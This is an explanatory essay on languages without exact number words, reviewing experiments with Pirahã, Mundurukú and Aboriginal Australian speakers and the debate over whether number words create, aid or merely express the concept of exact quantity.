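# What cultures without number words reveal about learning concepts from language alone

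## What does it mean for a language to have no numbers?

An anumeric language is a language with no words for exact quantities. Its speakers can say that a basket holds a few fish or many, but they have no word for seven and, in the best-documented case, no word for one. In 1689 John Locke mentioned the Tupinambá of Brazil as an example of a people whose language had very few number words. Since the early 2000s psychologists have used such languages to study how far thought depends on language. Their central question is whether a person with no word for seven can think of exactly seven things.

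Anyone can see that a tree with thirty coconuts has more than a tree with ten, but it is harder to identify an exact quantity, which changes if someone adds or removes a single item. In *How Do You Count Without Numbers?*, an essay for the magazine Sapiens, Caleb Everett asks how someone who does not count could tell whether a tree holds seven coconuts or eight. Everett, an anthropologist who spent part of his childhood among speakers of an anumeric language, stresses that anumeric people are cognitively normal and know their surroundings far better than visitors do, so a general lack of ability would not explain any trouble they have with the coconuts.

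### Anumeric and nearly anumeric languages

The best-documented language without numbers is Pirahã, which about 700 people speak along the Maici river in the Brazilian Amazon. It has three words for quantity, which Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, translates as "small size or amount", "somewhat larger size or amount" and "many". Earlier researchers had translated the first two as "one" and "two", but Frank et al. (2008) concluded from tests with speakers that Pirahã has no means of expressing an exact quantity. Few other languages are serious candidates. Harald Hammarström, a linguist who surveys number words worldwide, finds very good evidence of inexact words for both "one" and "two" in only one other language, Ninam, from the Yanomami family of Brazil.

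Nearly anumeric languages, which have exact words only up to about five, are much more common. Hammarström (2015), in *Restricted Numeral Systems and the Hunter-Gatherer Connection*, counted 1,093 languages with a "restricted" numeral system among the 6,880 with published data, or about one in six. Under this strict definition, a language has simple number words only up to two or three (usually two), and its speakers express larger numbers either vaguely or, up to about ten, by adding ones, twos and threes together.

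Other counts are lower. *A phylogenetic analysis of numeral anchor choice* (Verkerk, Castillo Atehortua and Rzymski, 2025) cites a sample by the linguist Bernard Comrie in which 20 of 196 languages have restricted systems. Comrie included any system that does not go much above twenty. This criterion is looser than Hammarström's and should catch more languages, so the lower share probably reflects the choice of languages. Hammarström counted every language with data, including many small ones from regions where short systems are normal, such as Australia. *On the grammar of restricted-range numeral systems* (Bowern, 2025) reports that 139 of 189 Indigenous Australian languages have words only up to three or four.

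Most speakers of languages with restricted number systems are, or until recently were, hunter-gatherers. Hammarström tried to count only independent cases, so that large language families would not weigh too heavily, and found restricted systems, either attested or inferred, in 120 of 196 hunter-gatherer cases and 8 of 132 others. The reason is unclear. A lack of trade is an unlikely explanation, since hunter-gatherers trade everywhere, and one trade pidgin in South America even took the Spanish word for twenty and used it to mean "many". People with few number words may still keep exact track of some things by using fingers, tallies or another language's numerals. An ethnographer quoted by Hammarström saw a pregnant Kua woman in the Kalahari reckon nine months by counting moons.

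Reports that a language has no numbers can also be wrong. In 2004 the linguist R. M. W. Dixon wrote that Jarawara, another language of the Brazilian Amazon, had no native number words, which would have made it one of the most extreme cases on record. His report helped to prompt *Numerical cognition among speakers of the Jarawara language* (2012), a pilot study that gave seven speakers three of the tests earlier used with the Pirahã. The speakers generally did well, and they turned out to have a native number system that reaches twenty. Caleb Everett published the correction in *A Closer Look at a Supposedly Anumeric Language* (2012). If the researchers had trusted Dixon's description, they could have taken the test results as strong evidence that exact number does not depend on words. In a milder case, linguists had credited Awetý with five or ten number terms until da Silva Sinha and colleagues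 (2026) documented twenty.

Some errors go in the opposite direction. A dictionary of Sharanawa, a language of the Peruvian Amazon, lists numbers up to twenty. For *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025), Zariquiey, Núñez and colleagues asked fifteen speakers of Sharanawa and six closely related languages to name quantities of pebbles and sticks, and found that the speakers largely improvised above two. They accepted eight different expressions for "seven", all variations on "hand and two". Three speakers of one language held up four, two and three fingers respectively while saying "three". When the participants described how they prepare food and medicine, they gave quantities in Spanish. Even the word for "one" can mean "a few", and the word for "two" is closer to "pair".

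Whether such a language is anumeric depends partly on what counts as a number word. "Pair" names an exact quantity, but nobody counts "single, pair". Zariquiey and colleagues suggest that languages without true numerals may once have been the norm in Amazonia, which is a large historical claim to rest on one branch of one language family. The narrower lesson about method is more secure. Some languages recorded as having words for "one, two, many" may have no exact number words at all, because a linguist who asks a single speaker for "one" and "two" will usually get two words. Finding out what those words mean requires showing several speakers many different quantities and seeing which words they use. The psychologist Michael Frank (2012) had already drawn this lesson from Pirahã in *Cross-cultural differences in representations and routines for exact number*.

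### Estimating and keeping track

People who lack number words still judge quantities, as infants and many animals do. Two mental systems make this possible. The first, parallel individuation, is the ability to keep track of up to three or four separate items at once without counting. A woman with three children at the riverbank notices when one has wandered off because she is keeping track of each child. Hammarström points out that most restricted numeral systems stop at about the largest quantity people can recognise at a glance.

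For larger sets there is the approximate number system, which estimates a quantity with an error that grows with the quantity itself. Psychologists measure the error with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a person's answers divided by their mean:

CV = SD / mean

If the CV stays the same as the sets get bigger, the person is probably estimating. Everett reports a CV of about 0.15 for Pirahã speakers in most of the experiments with them. If someone with that CV sees four items, their estimates will have a standard deviation of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 items. If the estimates follow a normal distribution centred on the true number, and the person rounds each one to the nearest whole number, the answer is right whenever the estimate falls between 3.5 and 4.5, which happens about 60% of the time. With eight items the standard deviation doubles to 1.2, but the estimate must still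 fall within half an item of the true number, so the person is right only about 32% of the time.

For three items the same arithmetic gives about 73%, which is much worse than people do with three objects in plain view. This is one reason to think a separate system handles very small sets.

Counting produces a different pattern of errors, because people who count make mistakes by skipping an item or pointing to one twice. If each item carries the same small, independent risk of a slip, the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the set's size. The CV therefore falls as sets get larger, and a set four times as large has half the CV. Frank describes this pattern in people who count. The CV measures only how widely answers scatter, so a person who says "seven" every time there are eight items has a CV of zero despite always being wrong. Researchers therefore also report the share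 of correct answers.

Neither parallel individuation nor estimation can represent exactly seven. Parallel individuation works only up to three or four items, and for a person whose estimates have a coefficient of variation of 0.15, estimates of seven and eight things overlap heavily. English speakers can represent exactly seven by using a count list, the memorised sequence "one, two, three" and so on, and a counting routine in which they pair each item with the next word.

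People can match quantities exactly without a count list. In one-to-one matching, a person makes two sets equal by pairing each item in one with an item in the other, for example by laying one spoon beside each bowl until every bowl has a spoon. As Frank points out, someone can match seven items perfectly this way without ever representing seven. A person who succeeds has understood that the two sets should be exactly equal, but this doesn't show whether they could also hold "exactly seven" in mind with the bowls out of sight.

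### What language might contribute

Arguments about anumeric languages often run together three claims about what number words do.

The boldest view is that language creates the concept of exact number. On this view, a child starts with parallel individuation and estimation, and becomes able to think of exactly seven things only by learning a count list and working out how it relates to quantities. Someone who never learns such a list, or anything that does the same job, never acquires the concept. This is close to linguistic determinism, the strong claim that people cannot think certain thoughts if their language has no way to express them, which goes back to the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. Peter Gordon opened *Numerical cognition without words* (2004), a report of experiments with the Pirahã, by asking whether the language people speak can prevent them from entertaining some concepts.

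Frank defends a more modest claim, that number words are a tool. People can grasp that two sets are exactly equal without having words for how many items are in them. But without those words, they cannot easily remember a particular large number and work with it later, because "seven" is a compact label for a quantity that is otherwise hard to hold in memory. Frank and colleagues call this the "cognitive technology" view, and Everett takes a similar position. Everett cites a review by the psychologists Phillip Wolff and Kevin Holmes, who found no support for the idea that language determines the basic categories of thought, but found that it can make some distinctions hard to ignore and can augment certain kinds of thinking. Researchers usually call these weaker versions of Whorf's idea linguistic relativity.

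Language may also be merely the usual way to express exact number. People would then be born with number concepts, and a child who learns the word "seven" would be naming a concept they already have. The psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel developed a similar account in the 1970s. If this account is right, speakers of an anumeric language have number concepts and lack only the vocabulary and practice.

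The three claims lead to different expectations about a simple test. A researcher puts seven spools of thread on a table and asks someone with no number words to lay out the same number of balloons. If language only expresses the concept, the person should manage this once the request is clear, even after a cloth covers the spools, although lack of practice might cause some slips. If number words are a tool, the person should do well while the spools are in view and start to estimate when they are hidden. If language creates the concept, the person might think a roughly equal row is good enough even when the spools are in view. This last expectation is the least certain, because the person could match balloons to spools one by one without any idea of seven. Someone who holds that language creates the concept could therefore accept a perfect row and still deny that the person had thought of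 exactly seven things.

All of these tests are designed to find out whether language is necessary for humans to have the concept of exact number. A separate question is whether language is sufficient, so that a learner could acquire the concept from it alone. Language models raise this question because they learn number mostly from text, with little of the handling, sharing and pointing through which children learn it. The two answers could differ, because number words might be necessary for the concept but useless to a learner who had never dealt with objects.

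One well-documented person who had the concept of exactly seven without ever having had number words or any substitute for them would show that the words are not necessary. A person's failure to show the concept is harder to interpret. People who speak an anumeric language have usually also grown up without school, counting games or much use of money, and the lack of any of these could explain the failure.

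## What did the Pirahã do in number experiments?

Three teams have tested how Pirahã adults handle exact quantities, and most of their results agree. People match sets of up to two or three items well. With larger sets, they estimate whenever they have to remember the set or match it in a different arrangement. The teams' results differ on the easiest test, in which a person lays one object beside each object in a row. In one village people made almost no mistakes, and in another they got little more than half the rows right.

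The Pirahã are cognitively normal. Gordon's *Numerical Cognition Without Words* calls their hunting, spatial and linguistic skills remarkable and reports no clinical signs of impairment. Their estimates are about as precise as those of college students who estimate without counting.

### Gordon's eight tasks

Gordon visited the Pirahã three times and stayed with the linguists Daniel Everett (Caleb Everett's father) and Keren Everett (called Keren Madora in later papers), who had worked there for over twenty years. On the first visit, which lasted a week, Gordon looked for ways people might get beyond "one, two, many". They never added their quantity words together, as speakers of some nearly anumeric languages do. They sometimes held up fingers, but inaccurately. A man in his fifties held up five fingers and then three for four objects, and five for ten objects.

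Gordon ran the experiments during his second visit, which lasted two months. All six men from two villages took part, along with one woman, and four of the men supplied most of the data. Gordon sat opposite each person with a stick on the table between them. He laid out some objects on his side and asked the person to "make it the same" on theirs, usually with AA batteries. Six of the eight tasks were versions of this.

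In the simplest version of the task, Gordon laid out an evenly spaced row of batteries, and people tried to match it with batteries of their own. Laurence and Margolis (2007) report in *Linguistic Determinism and the Innate Basis of Number* that people matched every row of up to three batteries and about 75% of the rows of four to eight. When Gordon's row pointed away from the person, at right angles to the one they were building, accuracy was about 60% for three to eight batteries and zero for nine. When people saw a cluster of five or more nuts for only a second, they got fewer than half the trials right.

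Two of the matching tasks are weaker tests of number. One asked people to copy lines on paper, and they did very badly, but the Pirahã do not draw, and they produced even a single straight line with "heavy sighs and groans". In the other, Gordon spaced the batteries unevenly. Accuracy fell as the rows grew to six batteries, then rose to nearly perfect for rows of seven to ten. Gordon attributes this to the longer rows breaking up into clumps of two or three batteries, which people could match one clump at a time.

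The last two tasks required people to keep track of things they could no longer see. In one task, Gordon showed the person some nuts for about eight seconds, put them in a can and took them out one at a time, asking after each whether any were left. People made mistakes with as few as two nuts, and with five or more they were right less than half the time. In the other, he hid a sweet in a box with fish drawn on the lid, then offered the person that box and another with one fish more or fewer. People rarely beat chance when choosing between three fish and four, and even between one fish and two they did not get much above 75%. Anyone can tell one fish from two without number words, so part of the difficulty must have come from the demands on memory or from the game itself.

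Gordon then pooled the answers from four of the matching tasks. On average, people put out almost exactly the right number of batteries, which he took as proof that they understood the task and were trying to get it right. But for sets larger than three, the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, stayed near 0.15, a sign that they were estimating. He concluded that people who have never learned a number system cannot represent exactly four or five things, and he called the Pirahã "a rare and perhaps unique case for strong linguistic determinism".

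The scores on the simplest task do not fit this conclusion well. With a CV of 0.15, accuracy should fall by almost half between four batteries and eight, but Gordon's participants stayed near 75% throughout. They probably paired batteries one by one at least some of the time, and something other than estimation may have caused many of their errors. Gordon also tested each quantity just two or three times per person, so if only four men did a task, each percentage comes from only about ten answers.

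### A word for "one" that can mean six

In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) repeated several of Gordon's tasks in a different village, with Daniel Everett as translator. They also tested what the three Pirahã quantity words mean. Six adults watched a researcher build a set of thread spools from one to ten, and four watched the set shrink from ten to one. At each step the researcher asked how much or how many there were.

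The answers depended on whether the number of spools was increasing or decreasing. As the set grew, everyone said *hói* for one spool. They used *hoí* for two or more and *baágiso* for three or more, which would fit the meanings "one", "roughly two" and "many". As the set shrank, they used *baágiso* for seven to ten spools, *hoí* for four to ten, and *hói*, the supposed word for "one", for as many as six. *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*, a research page from the MIT laboratory of Edward Gibson, a cognitive scientist who worked on the study, attributes the shift to context, since four spools look like few after ten. O’Shaughnessy, Gibson and Piantadosi, in *The Cultural Origins of Symbolic Number* (2021), accordingly translate the three words as "few", "some" and "many".

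Gordon gave Science News a different explanation (*Numbers beyond words*, 2008). He compared the Pirahã words to the English phrase "a couple of", which usually means two but can stretch to slightly more. He thought the shrinking set had confused people because it gave them reason to use the word for "two" before the word for "one". Frank and colleagues had argued that a word with a fixed but approximate meaning should not change its range so much with context, and one to six is a wide range for a word that means "roughly one". But the disagreement matters little for the larger question, because neither side thinks that any of the three words names an exact quantity.

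*Hói* may still have two senses, "one" and "a few". Frank mentions this possibility in his 2012 review but objects that it does not explain when the exact sense would apply. The elicitation also tested only which words people produce. A fuller test would be the Give-N task, in which a researcher asks for a certain number of objects and sees how many the person hands over. According to Frank, nobody had yet tried it with the Pirahã.

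### Matching spools with balloons

For the matching tasks, Frank and colleagues tested seven men and seven women, who made up most of the adults in the village. The researchers laid out spools of thread and asked each person to put down the same number of uninflated balloons in a line. The Pirahã already knew both objects. Before most of the tasks, the researchers demonstrated by testing one another with two and then three spools. The participant then tried the same quantities, and the researchers corrected any mistakes.

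In the one-to-one task, the spools stood in an evenly spaced row, parallel to the line of balloons. People got 54 of 56 trials right, and one person made both errors. They still got 50 of 56 right when the researchers broke the row into irregular groups of two to four spools.

The Pirahã did much worse on the other three tasks. When the row of spools pointed away from them, they got 24 of 56 trials right. They also got 24 of 56 when the researchers laid out a row and then hid it behind a folder. In the hardest task, a researcher dropped the spools one by one into a cup that people could not see into, and the nine people who tried it got 12 of 36 right. The coefficients of variation for these three tasks were 0.16, 0.15 and 0.21.

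Estimation alone would produce almost exactly these scores. Each person had four scored trials per task. Judging by the set sizes on the laboratory's page, one trial used four spools and the other three used either 5, 7 and 10 or 6, 8 and 9. If estimates are normally distributed, as in the earlier example, people with a CV of 0.15 would get about 42% of these trials right, or 23 of 56. With the CV of 0.21 from the cup task, they would get about 11 of 36 right.

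The low score for the row at right angles is surprising because the spools stayed in view, so someone could touch each spool in turn and put down a balloon for it. Frank and colleagues argue that this requires keeping one's place with the eyes or fingers, and that the Pirahã had neither number words nor practice in such methods. Practice probably matters a good deal, since Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) report in *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation* that English speakers who were kept from counting found this task only slightly harder than the one-to-one task.

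Frank and colleagues concluded from the success on the one-to-one task that the Pirahã understand that one balloon too many or too few makes an answer wrong, even for large sets. If so, people can grasp exact equality without number words, and the strongest form of linguistic determinism is false. The researchers did not conclude that the Pirahã can think of exactly seven, because one-to-one matching does not require thinking of a specific number.

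Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, told Science News that the participants might have followed a rule with no number in it, such as "for each thing on your side, there's a thing on my side", and that the question about concepts like seven was still open. Gordon agreed, and Frank accepted that this was possible. The demonstrations make it more likely, because the researchers had placed each balloon directly in front of a spool and participants could copy them. Still, the participants had seen this done only with two and three spools. They applied it to sets of up to ten instead of making a line of about the right length, which suggests they understood that every spool needed its own balloon.

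### A different result in another village

Caleb Everett and Keren Madora published a third study in 2012. They tested fourteen adults whom neither earlier team had tested, in a house near the bridge where a highway crosses the Maici river. They used spools and balloons again and followed the 2008 procedure for three of the tasks. Caleb Everett compares their results with those from Xagiopai, the village where Frank's team had worked, about 50 kilometres from the highway. The last column of the table gives the scores that estimation alone would produce if both teams used the same set sizes.

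| Task | Xagiopai (2008) | Village by the highway (2012) | Estimation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one row | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 | about 23 of 56 |
| Row at right angles | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 | about 23 of 56 |
| Hidden row | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 | about 23 of 56 |

The gap between the villages on the one-to-one task is far too large to be chance. The people of Xagiopai were not better at tests in general, because the villages had identical scores on the two harder tasks. The score of 32 is higher than estimation would produce, which suggests that some people in the second village paired balloons with spools on some trials.

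The score of 54 supports the view of number words as a tool if it is typical of people without them. If the score of 32 is typical instead, people without number words often treat a roughly equal row as good enough even with everything in front of them, and Gordon's claim that they have no idea of exact quantity could still be true. The higher score is stronger evidence, because people can fail a matching task for many reasons but are unlikely to match ten spools repeatedly by accident. If even one village succeeded without any help from number words, the words are not necessary for exact matching. The dispute is therefore about whether the people of Xagiopai had such help.

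Frank and colleagues first attributed the difference between their result and Gordon's to his materials. His batteries stood on an uneven surface and may have rolled during a trial, while their spools stood on their flat ends on a flat table. This could explain some of the errors in Gordon's study, but not those in the second village, where people also used spools and balloons.

Another possibility is that people misunderstood what the researchers wanted. This is now the preferred explanation for Gordon's result on the MIT page, which says that he had no good translator. It cites Daniel Everett's recollection of a video in which someone tells a participant that Gordon "wants you to do it faster". Caleb Everett says instead that Gordon's study relied on a fluent translator. But Laurence and Margolis note that Gordon answered every attempt, right or wrong, with the same cheerful "aiyo!", roughly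 "OK!", which wouldn't have corrected anyone who thought an approximately equal row was fine.

Both teams have argued against misunderstanding as an explanation, but neither argument is strong. In 2008 Frank and colleagues reasoned that people who had not understood Gordon's request would make errors at random, whereas Gordon's participants made more errors with larger sets. Caleb Everett argues similarly from the roughly constant CV of his own participants. These arguments count against the idea that people had no notion of what to do, but people who took "the same" to mean "about the same" would estimate and produce exactly this pattern. A lack of demonstrations cannot easily explain the gap between the villages either, since Caleb Everett describes his tasks as exact replications of the 2008 ones.

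Misunderstandings did happen in other tests. In 2007 Gibson's team asked Pirahã adults to choose between two piles of sweets, for example five and six. All four people who took part asked what other goods the visitors had, then why they could not have all the sweets, and then took the nearest pile. Caleb Everett had a similar problem with a task meant to be more familiar. He stamped his foot while striking the ground with a log, as the Pirahã do when they dance at full moon, and asked ten people to repeat it. After two stamps they made 3.75 on average, and after five they made 6.5. Even people who were only estimating should have come close to two, so they may have been copying the activity without caring how many stamps there were. Everett suggests that the request may have been too unfamiliar.

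Caleb Everett thinks the most plausible explanation for the gap between the villages is that some people in Xagiopai had taken counting lessons, though he says he cannot be certain. Madora had lived there in the early and mid-2000s and had tried to teach people to count. She invented number words in Pirahã, the first that anyone had introduced into the language, and used matching exercises like those in the experiments. Frank's team did not know about these lessons. Madora reported that people did better at such exercises if they learned the new words.

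Frank replied in his 2012 review that the spool elicitation had found no sign of the invented words. He allowed that exposure to the words might have helped people work out how to match exactly, even if they had not kept them, but said the data could not settle this. According to the MIT page, nobody in the village could do any of the tasks that require counting.

The identical scores on the harder tasks support this reply. If people in Xagiopai had known usable words for the numbers up to ten, they could have counted the spools before the folder hid them, and they would have scored well above 24 of 56. But Madora's exercises may have taught them that a foreigner who lays out a row wants exactly the same number back, even if they gained no lasting knowledge of number words. Their success would then still count against the claim that people need number words to understand exact equality, but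 less decisively than success in a village where nobody had taken lessons.

### Counting lessons and the role of culture

*Cultural Constraints on Grammar and Cognition in Pirahã* (Everett, 2005) describes evening classes that Daniel Everett's family gave in 1980, before Madora's lessons in Xagiopai. The villagers had asked for the classes because they suspected that the riverboat traders who took their Brazil nuts and other forest products were cheating them. In a typical exchange, a Pirahã man points at goods on the boat until the owner says the man has been paid in full. He may ask for a whole roll of tobacco for a small sack of nuts, or a small piece for a large sack.

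In classes, Keren Everett tried to teach Pirahã men and women to count to ten in Portuguese, but none of them learned. Nobody learned to add three and one, or even to answer reliably that one and one make two. The students eventually decided that they could not learn the material.

Accounts differ on how long the classes lasted. In his 2005 article, Daniel Everett says twice that they lasted eight months, with a class every evening. Bower, in *The Pirahã Challenge* (2005), says that they ran for "the next few months" and that about 30 people attended regularly. A year later, Everett told Lessmoellmann in *Don't Count on It* that the family had tried for two months. Everett's article is probably the better source, because he wrote it himself and it gives more detail, but he was recalling events from 25 years earlier. Even two months would normally be long enough for a willing adult to learn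 ten words.

The adults had asked to be taught, but it is not clear that they wanted to learn. They started each class themselves, with enthusiasm, but were likely to change the subject or become irritated when a teacher suggested that a question had a preferred answer. The number words were Portuguese, a language they barely spoke. The family also gave reading classes, which the students later said they attended because it was fun to be together and because Everett made popcorn. The failure of the counting classes shows how little use the Pirahã had for counting as the Everetts taught it, but it is only weak evidence that they were unable to learn it.

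Daniel Everett thinks the explanation is cultural. He argues that the Pirahã talk only about things they have experienced directly or heard about from a living witness. Numbers apply to any set of things, seen or unseen, so on his account they don't fit this kind of talk. He connects the lack of numbers to other things he reports the Pirahã lack, including words for "all" and "every", simple colour words and creation myths. He rejects linguistic determinism because a lack of number words could hardly explain all of these. He presents his idea as supported by the evidence but not proven, and other linguists dispute both the principle and several of the facts behind it. He also says he has no grounds for claiming that the Pirahã cannot think beyond their immediate experience.

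In the 2006 interview, Daniel Everett went further and said that the Pirahã do not want to count. He disagreed with Gordon, who he thought had declared them incapable of it, and said that Pirahã children had learned numbers, although adults could not count a string of beads from one to nine. He did not say how many children had learned, how high they could count or who had tested them, so his report is anecdotal. It fits with Caleb Everett's opinion that the Pirahã would do very well on the matching tasks if they grew up with number words. If the report is accurate, neither being Pirahã nor speaking the language prevents a person from learning to count, and the adults' age, lack of practice or attitude to foreign knowledge holds them back. Daniel Everett also remembered a boy of about eleven who had learned to count, and said that the others shunned him.

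## What do the Mundurukú and Aboriginal Australian children add?

The Pirahã have no exact number words, so tests with them cannot show what difference a few such words would make. The Mundurukú of Brazil have words for one to five but seldom count with them. They were good at estimating large quantities but poor at exact subtraction. In Australia, Aboriginal children who knew only a few number words did as well on number tasks as Aboriginal children who spoke English. The Mundurukú research team concluded that exact arithmetic depends on language, while the Australian team concluded that number words are useful but unnecessary. The results conflict much less than the conclusions do, because most of the English-speaking children also did badly with large sets.

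### A word for five that can mean nine

About 7,000 people speak Mundurukú, a language of the Tupi family, in the Brazilian state of Pará. *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group* (Pica, Lemer and colleagues, 2004) reports tests of 55 Mundurukú speakers, 29 of them children. Some participants spoke Portuguese or had been to school, so the team divided them into six groups by age, bilingualism and schooling. Ten French speakers with an average age of 50 took the same tests.

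In the first test, people saw between 1 and 15 dots and said how many there were. Only the words for one and two had a fixed meaning. People also used the word for five, which translates as "one hand" or "a handful", for six to nine dots. For exactly five dots, they used it on only 28% of trials, and they used the word for four and the word for "few" on about 15% each. Above five, no expression made up more than 30% of the answers for any quantity. Someone who saw 13 dots answered "all the fingers of the hands and then some more".

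The Mundurukú words for three and four look like the remains of a more exact system. The word for three combines "your two arms" with "one", and the word for four adds another "one". But they do not build larger numbers this way, and they find combinations that would continue the series meaningless. Most people answered without counting. When Pica asked them to count, some could, by silently matching their fingers and toes to the dots, but very slowly.

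Pica and colleagues compare this loose use of number words to French or English speakers saying "ten people" when there are eight or twelve. The comparison works for round numbers, but English speakers rarely use "four" that loosely. Ariel and Levshina (2024) argue in *The counting principle makes number words unique* that number words in languages such as English have a single exact meaning, which speakers loosen by adding a word like "about" or "roughly". In the spoken part of a large collection of American English, speakers did this with 12% of numbers. They almost never put a word like "kinda" before a number, because no example of seven is better than another. The Mundurukú use their word for five more like English speakers use "handful" than "five".

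The Mundurukú therefore have number words without a habit of counting. Pica and colleagues suggest that number words may not be enough to give people a concept of exact number, and that a counting routine may matter more because it requires them to pair each object with exactly one word. The naming data fit this suggestion but cannot confirm it, because people who glance at dots on a screen may estimate when nothing depends on the answer, even if they could be exact. The Mundurukú could also lack a habit of counting because their number words are approximate, since a word that means "a handful" is not much use for counting.

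### Adding and subtracting dots

The Mundurukú can compare sets well above five, which suggests that some thinking about large quantities doesn't require number words. In one test, they saw two sets of 20 to 80 dots and pointed to the larger. Even the youngest group, with an average age under five, got 70.5% right, against 50% for guessing. Bilingual and schooled participants did no better than the others.

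Accuracy fell as the two sets became closer in size, among the French as well as the Mundurukú. Researchers summarise this kind of result with the Weber fraction, which plays the same role as the coefficient of variation but comes from comparisons instead of from the scatter of someone's answers. In the usual model, the chance of picking the larger of two sets, n₁ and n₂, is

P(correct) = Φ( |n₁ − n₂| / (w × √(n₁² + n₂²)) )

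where w is the Weber fraction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Mundurukú had a Weber fraction of 0.17 and the French one of 0.12. With 50 dots against 60, the model gives a Mundurukú participant about a 77% chance of being right and a French one about 86%. The gap is small, and Pica and colleagues think some of it may be due to distraction, since this was the first test that the Mundurukú took.

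They did even better at approximate addition. In a short animation, two sets of dots disappeared into a can, and people judged whether the total was larger or smaller than a third set. The lowest-scoring group got 80.7% right, and the Mundurukú were as precise as the French. They could not have done this by comparing only one of the two sets with the third, because they could still tell whether the total was larger when both sets were smaller than the third, even if the total differed from it by only 30%.

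The results were different for exact subtraction, where people saw one to eight dots, then saw some of them taken away, and had to say whether none, one or two remained. The Mundurukú were right almost every time if there were fewer than four dots at the start. Their accuracy then fell quickly, to 49.6% for problems that started with eight dots, where guessing gives 33.3%. The French participants' accuracy hardly fell. Their average age was 50, while more than half the Mundurukú participants were children, so age could exaggerate this contrast. But the decline also appeared in every group of Mundurukú adults.

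Estimation can explain the low score. With a Weber fraction of 0.17, a person's estimates of eight dots and seven dots have standard deviations of 1.36 and 1.19. When seven are taken from eight, the estimate of the remainder has a standard deviation of √(1.36² + 1.19²), or about 1.8, which is larger than the gap of one between neighbouring answers. If people chose whichever of zero, one and two was closest to their estimate, and each answer was correct equally often, they would get about 48% of these problems right, very close to the observed score. Pica and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the results for all eight starting sizes.

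They concluded that approximate arithmetic does not need language but that language plays a special part in exact arithmetic. The data support the first conclusion more directly than the second. In *Exact Equality and Successor Function*, Izard, Pica and colleagues (2008) separate two ideas needed to understand exact numbers. One is that two sets either match exactly or do not, and the other is that every number has a next number, which is exactly one more. In mathematics each idea implies the other, but a learner could acquire one first. Someone could have both ideas and still fail to subtract seven from eight, because the task requires holding two particular quantities in mind. The subtraction scores are therefore equally consistent with the view that number words are a tool and the view that they create the concept.

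### Where numbers go on a line

For *Log or linear?* (2008), Stanislas Dehaene, who also worked on the 2004 study, and several colleagues asked the Mundurukú to place numbers along a line. The Mundurukú gave small numbers more room than large ones, roughly as a logarithmic scale does. On a logarithmic line from 1 to 10, the number 3 falls almost at the midpoint, while on an evenly spaced line it falls less than a quarter of the way along.

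According to the summary in *Money counts*, people with and without schooling placed Mundurukú number words on a compressed scale. People with more years of schooling spaced Portuguese number words evenly. Dehaene and colleagues took this as a sign that the compressed scale is innate and the even one comes from education. The difference between the two sets of words fits the naming results, since only the Portuguese words came with lessons in counting.

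Other researchers doubt that the task reveals a mental number line. People may place a number by judging its proportion relative to the ends of the line, which can also produce a curved pattern. In *Number Concepts without Number Lines in an Indigenous Group*, Núñez, Cooperrider and Wassmann (2012) gave a similar task to the Yupno of Papua New Guinea. Unschooled Yupno adults have precise number concepts, but *More linear than log?* reports that they placed the numbers only at the two ends. A person can evidently understand exact numbers without spreading them along a line, so the Mundurukú's results on this task reveal little about whether they have exact number concepts.

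### Counters, bears and sticks

In *Numerical thought with and without words*, Butterworth, Reeve and colleagues (2008) tested 45 Aboriginal children aged four to seven. Of these, 20 spoke Warlpiri, 12 spoke Anindilyakwa and 13 were English speakers from a school in Melbourne. The researchers concluded that all three groups had the same number concepts, which is nearly the opposite of what Pica's team concluded.

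Warlpiri, a language of the Central Desert, has words for one, two and more than two. Anindilyakwa, the language of Groote Eylandt off the north coast, has words for one to five, ten, fifteen and twenty, which its speakers probably took from Macassan traders. Older women who knew the words said that people had used them to count turtle eggs. But children do not learn this system until adolescence, so young speakers are in much the same position as children whose language lacks number words.

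The researchers could not ask these children "how many?", so they used tasks that needed no number words. The Associated Press's *Researchers say numbers aren't needed to count* (2008) describes four of them, including a sharing task and an addition task. Almost all the children could share six or nine pieces of play dough equally among three toy bears. With seven or ten pieces, only a few thought of dividing the extra piece, all of them older children who did not speak English. To test addition, with sums such as 2 + 1 and 4 + 3, a researcher covered some counters, slid more under the cover and asked the child to lay out the total. The English speakers got fewer sums right than the other children, but the difference was not statistically significant.

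In another task, children put out one counter for each sound they heard, according to Brian Butterworth, the University College London neuroscientist who led the work. The Associated Press reports that the children heard taps, saw counters and said whether the numbers matched, but Butterworth's description is more likely to be right. He considers this the most striking result, because a child cannot match sounds to counters by remembering what something looked like.

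The sharing task is weaker evidence, because a child can deal out nine pieces one at a time to three bears without any idea of nine or three, just as a Pirahã adult can match balloons to spools.

The memory task has the most detailed results. In Butterworth and Reeve's *Verbal counting and spatial strategies in numerical tasks*, a researcher placed between two and nine counters on a mat, one by one, and covered them four seconds after placing the last. A native speaker of the child's language then asked the child to "make your mat like hers". Each child did 14 trials, half with the counters in irregular positions and half in regular patterns. Butterworth and Reeve sorted the children into three clusters by how well they did. The following results are averages of the cluster scores, weighted by the number of children in each cluster.

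| Group | Age | Children | Average correct (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers in Melbourne | 4–5 | 13 | 6.0 |
| Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa speakers | 4–5 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Warlpiri and Anindilyakwa speakers | 6–7 | 17 | 9.2 |

All the Melbourne children were four or five, so the fair comparison is between 6.0 and 6.5. The English speakers had no visible advantage, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a true difference of one trial in either direction. The older children scored higher, but there were no English speakers of their age to compare them with.

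### Copying the pattern

The groups had similar scores but approached the task differently. The children from the Northern Territory often placed the counters where they had been on the researcher's mat, although the researchers had demonstrated correct answers that ignored position. Most of the younger ones fell into the lowest-scoring cluster, and even these children copied the layout in 74% of their correct answers for small irregular sets. Children in the corresponding Melbourne cluster did so in 25% of theirs, and in none of their correct answers for large sets.

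Butterworth and Reeve connect this with earlier research by Judith Kearins, who found that Aboriginal children remembered the positions of objects better than non-Aboriginal children did. In *Counting is not the only way to add up* (2010), a press release from the Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER), Reeve suggests that children who learn mostly by watching may develop this skill earlier.

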